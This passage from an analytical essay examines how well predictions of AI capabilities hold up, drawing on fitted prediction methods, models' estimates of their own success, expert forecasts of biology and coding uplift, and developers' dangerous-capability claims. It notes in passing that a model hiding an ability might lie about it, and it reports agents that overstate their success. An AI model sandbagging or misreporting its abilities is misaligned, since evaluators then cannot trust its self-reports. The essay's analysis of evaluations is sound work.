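A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question did equally well at sorting familiar questions. On new benchmarks, its AUROC fell to 0.69 and its calibration error rose to 12 points. So ratings of a question's demands seem to predict success on new benchmarks better than its wording does.

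The averages hide differences between models. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 results, the calibration error for GPT-4o rose from 1 point on familiar questions to 6 on new benchmarks. For o1, a stronger reasoning model, it stayed between 1 and 2 points, but AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.71. The probabilities for o1 were still about right on average but were much less useful for predicting which questions it would fail. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that their collection has few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models.

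Later papers build on *General scales*. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties the levels to the estimated share of the world's population that could answer each question, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose small sets of test questions.

### How much can users rely on the predictions?

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) measures how many questions a user could safely give a model, using a method that predicts the model's mistakes. The user sets a tolerable error rate, such as 10%, and rejects the questions with the lowest predicted chance of success until the model's error rate on the rest is below that limit. The score is the share of questions that remain.

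Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 models, each with 12 simple prediction methods based on the text of the question, for a total of 492 pairs. The methods were trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. On the rest, most methods were close to chance at telling successes from failures, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs could keep a good share of the questions while limiting errors to 20%, but far fewer at 10%. With limits stricter than 5%, no pair could keep more than a tiny share. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, another benchmark. The researchers note that people need very low error rates when an AI system poses catastrophic risks.

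These results look much worse than those of Zhou and colleagues, but their test mixed benchmarks on which GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% to 99%. A method could therefore do well just by recognising which benchmark a question resembled. Even their comparison method based on the words in the question had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar material. Predicting mistakes within a single benchmark is probably harder.

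Much of the current interest is in agents, which work through a task in many steps with the help of tools. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend item response theory to coding agents by splitting ability into two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions:

σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

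Some researchers estimate the difficulty of a new task from its description, code, tests and reference solution. This could save money, since they put the average cost of running an agent on one popular benchmark of software bugs at $350 to $500.

When the data included a model and a scaffold separately but not together, AUROC for the new combination was 0.92 to 0.93. For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, it was 0.76 to 0.84. For entirely new benchmarks, the best method reached 0.70 on one and 0.74 on another, compared with 0.91 for a version that had seen all the results. Ge and colleagues call their predictions for new benchmarks a coarse first estimate. They didn't report calibration error, and AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

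*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as a panel of experts. On two hacking benchmarks, the panel received the success rates of all but one of about 20 agents and estimated the missing rate. On one of the benchmarks, CyberGym, the largest error came when the missing rate belonged to an agent better than all the others. Evaluators face the same situation whenever a developer releases a new best model.

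### Asking the model itself

An approach that takes less work is to ask the model for its chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

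In a second experiment, each model was offered nine programming tasks in a row. It could decline a task, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. It had a 50% chance of being able to do each task, and it could see how its earlier attempts had turned out. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still became more cautious, accepted about half the offers and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. The models' choices were reasonable given the probabilities they stated, so their bad decisions came mostly from errors in those probabilities.

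Models' estimates didn't reliably improve during a task, either. Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new estimate after every action on 499 longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found an even larger error after the work was finished. A Gemini agent predicted a 77% success rate, but the true rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

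The wording of the question also affects how accurately models assess themselves. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models' self-assessments with their accuracy on standard tasks. When asked how confident they were, eleven models overestimated their accuracy by 10 to 41 percentage points, and Claude underestimated its accuracy by about 3. When the question was about the effort a task would take, the estimates derived from Claude's answers were 17 points too low. Those derived from a Llama model's answers were 12 points too low, compared with 25 points too high for the confidence question.

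If a model's stated probabilities are consistently wrong, an evaluator can adjust them to match the model's record. Training can also improve the estimates. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to give better probabilities before and after reasoning, and their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions. But both methods require tasks with known outcomes that are similar to the tasks being predicted, and a model that hides an ability might also lie about having it.

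Some of the overconfidence may come from how the models were tested. For the short tasks, Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't solve a problem before estimating their chances. A model that estimated an 80% chance of success but succeeded 50% of the time might have been more accurate about how well it could do with reasoning switched on. This can't explain all of the overconfidence, because models with reasoning switched on were overconfident on the longer tasks too.

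### Why a good record may not carry over

An average calibration error of 4 points hardly matters when the probability is 70%, but it matters a great deal when the probability is 1% and safeguards are justified above 5%. The average is also a poor guide to errors on unusual questions. If 16 of the 16,108 questions in Zhou and colleagues' collection resembled a dangerous task, and all 16 predictions were off by 50 points, the overall calibration error would rise by at most 0.05 points.

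Small details of the method also matter more far from the data. For a task slightly beyond a model's ability, with a gap of 0.5, logistic curves with discriminations of 1 and 0.5 give chances of success of 38% and 44%, and it would take many results to tell which is right. With a gap of 6, they give 0.25% and 4.7%, a nineteenfold difference. Zhou and colleagues use ratings that stop at "5+". When they fit their ability curves, they add an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. This is a sensible way to make the curve come down, but it makes the far end largely an assumption.

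More data would help, but few claims about dangerous abilities, such as the ability to attack power stations, are ever shown to be true or false. The available benchmarks also test different kinds of tasks from those in such attacks. Zhou and colleagues' collection consists of written questions, which don't require the long sequences of actions that an attack would involve.

Even a large set of relevant results is limited by the elicitation that produced it. A method fitted to GPT-4 Turbo's results in Meta's original buffer-overflow tests would have predicted very low scores on similar programs, and those predictions would have been well calibrated for further runs with Meta's prompt. But Naptime showed that the model could score higher with a different set-up, so the predictions would have underestimated what it could do.

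In Ge and colleagues' formula, if a model and its scaffold together fall 3 units short of a task's difficulty, the probability of success is 5%. A scaffold that is 3 units better raises it to 50%. The formula can make this correction only for scaffolds already in the data, so it can't account for one that nobody has built yet. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding the model's ability to the scaffold's may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

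Researchers could measure some of these problems by testing the method on harder cases. Most of the tests described here leave out random questions or whole benchmarks. To match the safety problem more closely, researchers could fit the method to quick runs of older models on easier tasks, then predict how the newest model will do on the hardest tasks after months of careful elicitation. The calibration error would probably be much larger than 4 points, but it would give evaluators a better idea of how far to trust a computed probability about a dangerous ability.

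## How well do outsiders judge models that already exist?

Most people who judge AI models, including biologists, economists, professional forecasters and programmers, rely on what they have read and their own experience with the models rather than on a fitted formula. Researchers have occasionally asked such people for numerical predictions before showing them the result, so we can check how close they came.

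### Twenty-eight tasks for GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players see a question and its correct answer, then give the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4 got it right. The first question asks for the capital of France, and others involve Wordle, a chess move and a drawing of the American flag. All of them are about GPT-4 as it was at its launch in March 2023. Carlini made the game that August, so players were judging a model that already existed.

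The game uses log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Answering 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69 per question. One of Carlini's results pages lists the average loss of other players on each of the 28 tasks, and the mean of those averages is 1.40. Giving the correct outcome a 25% probability every time would produce about the same loss. On 26 of the tasks, players would have done better on average by answering 50%. The exceptions were the capital of France (0.12) and integration by parts (0.56).

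A few extreme answers could be enough to produce these averages, so they don't show that most players did worse than they would have by answering 50%. The largest loss on the page is 6.91, which a player gets for giving 0.1% to what happened. If one player in ten did that on a question and the other nine said 50%, the average loss would be 1.31.

The page also gives the losses of one player, who was 99.9% sure of 13 answers and wrong about three of them. Those three mistakes make up 60% of the player's total loss. The player's average loss was 1.23 over all 28 tasks, but 0.55 over the other 25. A more cautious player, whose losses appear on another of Carlini's results pages, never gave the actual outcome a probability below about 10% and had an average loss of 0.85. The two players were on the right side of 50% about equally often, 15 and 14 times out of 28. The second player had a lower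 loss mainly because they were less sure, but still did worse than someone who always said 50%.

Players volunteered and had nothing at stake, so some may have answered carelessly. Others played long after 2023 and may have had a newer model in mind, despite Carlini's warning that current models probably behave differently. The tasks may be unusually tricky. Carlini invites visitors to send in questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses", and if the original 28 were of that kind, players would probably do better on ordinary tasks. The table of losses doesn't list which tasks GPT-4 solved, so readers can't tell from it whether players overestimated or underestimated the model.

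### What people infer from one right answer

People usually try a model on a few questions and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess. They asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed the participants how a model had answered a different question and asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 examples with questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

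For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The changes that did occur were consistent enough for a small language model trained on the examples to predict from the text which pairs would produce them. Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to simulate which questions people would hand over to various models. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but the largest did worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because a short interaction had made people too confident about what else the models could do.

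A better model can produce worse results if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model's user has 100 questions of each kind. The first user asks only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The second sees the model solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do all three kinds, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs 50 cents, the first user makes $100 and the second makes $150. But if a wrong answer costs $3, the second user loses $100, while the first still makes $100.

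A teacher who made the same assumption about a student would usually be right. People seem to judge models using habits that work for judging each other, but models' abilities are distributed differently. However, the finding about large models comes from a simulation based on reactions to single answers, while someone who uses a model every day has many chances to notice where it fails.

Failures can mislead people too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which compares people's beliefs about accuracy with Bayesian updating, describes earlier experiments in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. It also describes research suggesting that users give visible failures more weight than successes. People may therefore overrate or underrate a model depending on which of its answers they see first.

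### When would AI match the best virologists?

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median respondent expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

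The date affected the experts' own risk estimates. The median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents this result under the heading "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities". Underestimating current capabilities would be a mistake about finished models, so it matters which models existed when people answered. A TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh dates the survey to between December 2024 and February 2025, and the public couldn't use o3 until April. A respondent could have known everything about the models then available and still have gotten the date wrong by expecting slower progress.

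Earlier models were already strong, though. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, compared models with individual virologists on questions chosen to fit each virologist's expertise. These results come from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*:

| Date | Event | Result against individual virologists |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro released | Better than the median |
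| October 2024 | New version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released | 75th percentile |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | Experts and forecasters answer the survey | – |
| April 2025 | o3 released | Better than 94% |

The respondents probably did underrate the models of the day, since even SecureBio was surprised to learn that AI had overtaken the median virologist a year earlier. But their answers about dates can't confirm this. Suppose one respondent thought the best existing model beat 75% of virologists and expected slow progress, while another thought it beat 10% and expected fast progress. Both might have answered 2031, though only the second would have been wrong about a finished model. To tell them apart, the institute would have had to ask what score a named model would get.

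The percentiles also don't show whether a model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already have matched the best team, because they compare models with individuals. The survey question was about the best team.

Progress was fast. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the test's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that time. That analysis came out after the survey, so respondents couldn't have read it.

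Some of the error may have come from overrating virologists, who averaged only 22% on questions in their own areas. SecureBio says individual experts did worse than it had expected at finding the answer their colleagues agreed on. The people who knew most about virology may also have had little experience with the models. When SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether they currently used language models in their work, all said no.

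### Beginners in a virus laboratory

A model can give good advice on an experiment that a beginner still can't carry out. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI gave beginners any uplift, meaning an improvement over what similar people could do without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

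The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research. Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, as did four of the 77 with AI.

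Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the last month of the trial, so the forecasters were judging models that already existed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the forecasts of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were the median predictions of how many participants would complete all three tasks:

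| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the forecasting error for the group with AI. Four successes out of 77 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for the underlying success rate, which excludes even the superforecasters' forecast of 16%. For the group without AI, the interval is about 2% to 15%, so the overall median forecast of 12% could have been right.

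The people who designed the trial had been even more optimistic. They chose the number of participants by assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It shows that beginners with AI rarely completed the tasks, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped somewhat.

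The partial results suggest that AI helped. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the participants with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing the three main tasks by 1.3, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.35.

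The forecasts look less bad on this measure. The medians for all 77 people imply that AI would multiply success by about 2.25, just inside that range. The superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2, and the virologists' a factor of 1.33, almost exactly the estimate. Dividing one median by another is crude, because individual forecasters may have had quite different ratios in mind. But it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was expecting far too many beginners to succeed with the internet alone. The effect they added for AI was fairly modest.

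So it would be rash to conclude that superforecasters understand AI better than virologists do. Parry and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the forecasters to check how much the ranking depended on who happened to be in each group. The superforecasters' medians were lowest and the virologists' highest in over 75% of the samples. This is reasonable evidence about these groups, but it concerns a single trial.

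Between the second and eighth weeks of the study, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to think it was helping less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A better-trained group might have got more out of the same models. The participants received a four-hour lesson in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. One of the trial's leaders points out in an essay published by METR that such trials measure the users' skill as well as the model's ability, and that they may understate what people could do with the same models after months of practice or with tools that others had built around them. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the forecasters were judging what these users could do with the models.

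### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Most of those who used it worked with Cursor, a code editor, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

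| | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been small, but every forecast was well outside that range. Using the tools throughout the study barely changed the developers' opinion of them.

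The experts had a financial reason to be accurate. They predicted a ratio, the time without AI divided by the time with it, and received up to $50 according to this formula, or nothing if it came out negative:

$50 × (1 − (true ratio − predicted ratio)²)

The true ratio was 1/1.19, or 0.84. An economist who predicted 39% less time, a ratio of 1.64, would have earned about $18, and someone who predicted no effect would have earned about $49.

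This formula rewards experts for reporting the average ratio they expect, which makes them look slightly more optimistic than they are. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to have no effect or to halve the time. The two ratios are 1 and 2, so the best answer is 1.5, which converts to 33% less time, although the expert expects an average saving of only 25%. This difference can't explain the whole error, because the expert would still have predicted a saving when there was none.

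The forecasters had some reason to expect a speedup. Earlier experiments had found speedups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks such as writing a very simple web server. In METR's trial, the programmers worked on large projects that they already knew well, with more than a million lines of code on average. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say that better prompts, better software around the model or fine-tuning might still produce a speedup in the same setting. The experts therefore misjudged how much these developers would gain from the tools.

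METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI even for pay, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

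None of this makes the 2025 forecasts more accurate, because they were about older models. In the new data, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where the developer had expected a substantial saving. The developers may therefore have been better at picking suitable tasks than at estimating how much time AI would save, although this estimate comes from the same skewed sample.

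People now report much larger speedups from AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Tools had improved a great deal by then, so some of the speedup is surely real, but nobody timed the respondents. On a related question about the value of their work, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR suggests this is because they remembered how wrong the developers in its first trial had been.

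### Do people underrate test scores and overrate usefulness?

These results suggest that people underestimate how well AI does on benchmarks and overestimate how well it does in practice. Parry and colleagues draw a similar contrast, noting that benchmark scores have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

| Exercise | Were people's estimates too high or too low? | Did the models exist when people answered? |
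|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 game | The published averages don't say | Yes |
| Virology test | Too low | Only some; o3 came out later |
| Laboratory trial | Too high | Yes |
| Coding trial | Too high | Yes |

A plausible reason for such a pattern is that a benchmark question contains most of what the model needs, while a laboratory task also requires a user who has steady hands and notices bad advice. Someone impressed by a model's answers could easily assume that the laboratory task will succeed too, much as the people in Vafa and colleagues' simulation assumed that a model good at one kind of question would be good at others.

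But the pattern has other possible explanations. The one clear underestimate was about a future date, and both overestimates were about models people could already use. Perhaps people underrate the speed of progress and overrate current models, whether the task is a benchmark or practical work. Or forecasters may overrate other people. Overrating virologists would lead them to expect AI to take longer to match those experts, and overrating beginners would lead them to expect too many to succeed in a laboratory. That would explain both biology results without any error about AI, but not the coding result.

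The overestimates of uplift may not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of social-science experiments tend to overestimate treatment effects. That is a good reason to lower an outsider's estimate of practical uplift somewhat, even if the apparent pattern in AI forecasts is due to chance.

The pattern could well be an accident, because only three of the exercises have a known direction of error. If each error were equally likely to go either way, there would be eight possible combinations, and the observed one would occur one time in eight. The reverse pattern, three overestimates, or three underestimates would have been just as striking, so half of the possible combinations would have seemed to reveal something about human judgement.

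All 77 forecasters in the laboratory study predicted the same trial, so their number adds little evidence about how well outsiders judge models. The two biology surveys also came from the same institute and drew on similar kinds of people.

The last three exercises also provide little evidence about calibration, because the published results are mostly medians and averages. Only Carlini's game collected probabilities for many yes-or-no claims about a finished model, and it had the least control over who answered.

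## Have developers' own estimates proved calibrated?

Developers should be the best judges of their own models, because they have the weights, can remove the safety training, and have staff who use the models every day. But they have rarely published probabilities about what a finished model can do. The clearest exception is from May 2024, when Anthropic reported its tests of Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model.

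### Three percentages for Claude 3

After testing Opus, Anthropic's teams informally estimated its chance of crossing the company's yellow lines with three more months of work on elicitation and no more pretraining (the first and longest stage of training):

| Warning level | Estimated chance of crossing it |
|---|---|
| Acting autonomously | 30% |
| At least one of those for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 30% |
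| Hacking | 5% |

These were rough guesses, but they applied to a specific finished model, elicitation period and set of tests. The autonomy line was especially concrete. It used five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. Opus passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and to cross the line it had to pass at least half the tasks, which meant three.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an outcome for any of the three estimates. The three months would have ended in August 2024, but Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) dates the arrival of a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 20 June. The company's practice was to retest its most capable model every three months, and Opus was no longer its most capable model.

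Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* comes closest to settling the three claims, and it provides weak evidence that they were false. The new model solved 64% of an internal set of coding problems, compared with 38% for Opus, and still didn't exceed the company's safety thresholds. If a stronger model stayed below the thresholds, Opus probably would have too. But Anthropic had refined its threat models and designed new tests, so the thresholds may have changed. It also warned that safety training might have made the model hedge its answers and score lower. And only about a month had passed since the estimates, so most of the extra elicitation was still to come.

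Anthropic had said from the start that the lines would probably change. One contributor allowed for this, but others may not have. Suppose one person gives Opus a 45% chance of crossing the current line, but sees a 50% chance that the company will switch to a harder line, which Opus has only a 15% chance of crossing. That person's overall estimate is 30%. A colleague who considers only the current line, and gives Opus a 30% chance of crossing it, reports the same number. If the company does switch, and Opus crosses the old line but not the new one, the colleague's claim is true and the first person's is false.

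The phrase "no additional pretraining" also does not rule out fine-tuning. Anthropic acknowledged that month that there is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training a model to have it. Someone would have had to decide how much fine-tuning to allow before the claims could be settled.

The 5% is hard to interpret for a different reason. The same contributor said he had done enough calibration training to avoid very low probabilities. Avoiding them is usually a good habit, but it means the 5% might have been either the teams' real estimate for hacking or the lowest number anyone was willing to give.

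### What a score would have shown

Suppose Anthropic had settled all three claims and the claims were independent. For each of the two most likely outcomes, the table gives the average Brier score and how probable the outcome would be if the right probabilities were Anthropic's, much lower or much higher.

| Outcome | Anthropic's Brier score | If 30%, 30% and 5% were right | If 10%, 10% and 1% were right | If 60%, 60% and 30% were right |
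|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three false | 0.06 | 47% | 80% | 11% |
| Only one of the 30% claims true | 0.19 | 40% | 18% | 34% |

A score of 0.06 is much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time, but the much lower probabilities would have scored 0.007. The result would have been less than twice as likely under those probabilities as under Anthropic's. If one of the 30% claims had come true, the score would have been three times worse, although under Anthropic's estimates that outcome was almost as likely as the one that scores 0.06. That outcome would hardly have distinguished Anthropic's estimates from the much higher ones.

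In reality the claims were probably correlated, so they would have revealed even less.

### "On the cusp"

Since then, developers have mostly used words rather than numerical probabilities. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, reviewed the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models weren't too dangerous. He thought the companies' tests were too weak, as the RE-Bench scores suggest, but his main complaint was that the companies didn't explain how their results supported their conclusions.

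OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, its o3 model scored close to the highest level the test could usefully measure, and on the others it matched or beat human experts. Stein-Perlman found no explanation of why OpenAI concluded from these results that o3 was just below the danger level instead of above it.

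Google DeepMind said it cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model didn't yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended testing by experts, but the only scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether the company thought Gemini was weaker than an expert, or thought a model could outscore experts on such tests and still be safe.

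Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4 below its "thresholds of concern" for biological weapons. It listed thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones determined its conclusion. On hacking, it reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks. The older model had already passed two, so Opus 4 must have done well, but Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4 lacked dangerous hacking abilities.

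Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic had earlier called one of its biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic reported scores below the threshold without mentioning its earlier assessment.

One reader defended the high thresholds by arguing that a model might need very high scores before it was dangerous in practice, because real work requires remembering things over a long period and learning along the way, and current tests don't. In Active Site's virus laboratory, access to models that wrote good answers did not clearly help beginners do the work, which gives this argument some support. But the reader couldn't see why, on that view, Anthropic would treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. The argument also defends the companies' conclusions better than it defends their reports, since a company that held this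 view could have stated it and given the score that would change its conclusion.

Stein-Perlman did accept that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest the ability was missing.

A phrase like "on the cusp" is almost impossible to refute. Even if no model helps novices make a weapon for another year, the models could still have been close to doing so.

### Acting as if the model were dangerous

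In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons such as a pandemic virus. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* quotes Anthropic as calling the step "precautionary and provisional" and saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

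A year before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had adopted a policy of showing that its models lacked the most dangerous abilities or, if it couldn't, acting as though they had them. It did the latter with Opus 4. Sonnet 4, released at the same time, got lighter protections because the company still believed it could rule out the risk.

A precaution can't be judged true or false, although it can be wasteful. This made Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 hard to interpret for people betting on a prediction market, who wondered whether it meant the company had claimed that the model passed its weapons threshold. One bettor thought it probably didn't yet, because Anthropic had said it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 was definitely past the threshold.

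By 2026 Anthropic had new names for the levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June the company said it was treating Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states a belief that could turn out to be false: "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities".

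The change may reflect stronger evidence or just different wording. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from later in 2026, Anthropic went back to "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". In a record of the company's beliefs, only the September statement should count as a claim that a model has the ability.

Anthropic's judgements about CB-2 are also beliefs. It thought Mythos 5 fell short of that level, but called this much less clear than its judgements about previous models. It also thought Mythos 5.1 fell short, "with some uncertainty".

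### Was the precaution for Opus 4 a mistake?

In Active Site's trial, which included Opus 4, beginners with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the three main tasks. This result does not by itself show that Anthropic was too cautious.

How much the trial should change anyone's mind depends on what counts as significant help. Suppose it means doubling the odds that a beginner succeeds, and someone gave a 30% probability to Opus 4 helping that much. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect, so knowing only that it found no significant effect would lower the 30% to about 22%. The group with AI also did slightly worse than the group without it, and taking that into account lowers the probability to roughly 15%.

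In the earlier example, safeguards were worth their cost if the probability was above 5%. A company with those costs should have kept the safeguards even after seeing the result, and Anthropic had to decide before the trial began.

The trial also tested something narrower than the ASL-3 threshold. People with some technical training might get more from the same model than these beginners did. The tasks covered part of the work of making a virus and none of the work of making a chemical weapon. Participants could use several companies' models, so the result isn't specific to Opus 4.

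The trial is also some evidence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were right to say in 2025 that their models weren't yet past the danger level for novices, because it included their models. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Anthropic's September judgement that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities doesn't contradict the trial's results.

### Sixteen employees and one box to tick

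By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. This was similar in form to the Claude 3 estimates, which also concerned a finished model and a three-month period. But the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 0.1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

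Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five of them had first given a different answer. After contacting them, the company concluded that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the original question. An accurate summary would therefore have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up.

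Contacting only the people with worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose six employees misread the question, and three answered too high and three too low. Following up only on the high answers corrects those three mistakes and leaves the low ones. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

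The form's wording may have influenced people's answers. It opened by describing the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level out or in, and its key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either an option such as "<1%" or a blank space for any percentage. METR also doubted that employees are calibrated about such things at all, because the programmers in its own trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

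The question was also too narrow. Suppose a model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Research could speed up enormously, and the employees could still truthfully answer that the model hadn't replaced a researcher.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. By then the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field, and METR had tested it too. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR says, it would probably have disagreed. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions.)

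The employees were probably right, but their answers can't show whether they were calibrated. If the claim was false, an answer of "less than 50%" could have a Brier score anywhere between 0 and 0.25. All 15 answers were about one model, so they amount to little more than one correct forecast.

### A formula filled in with words

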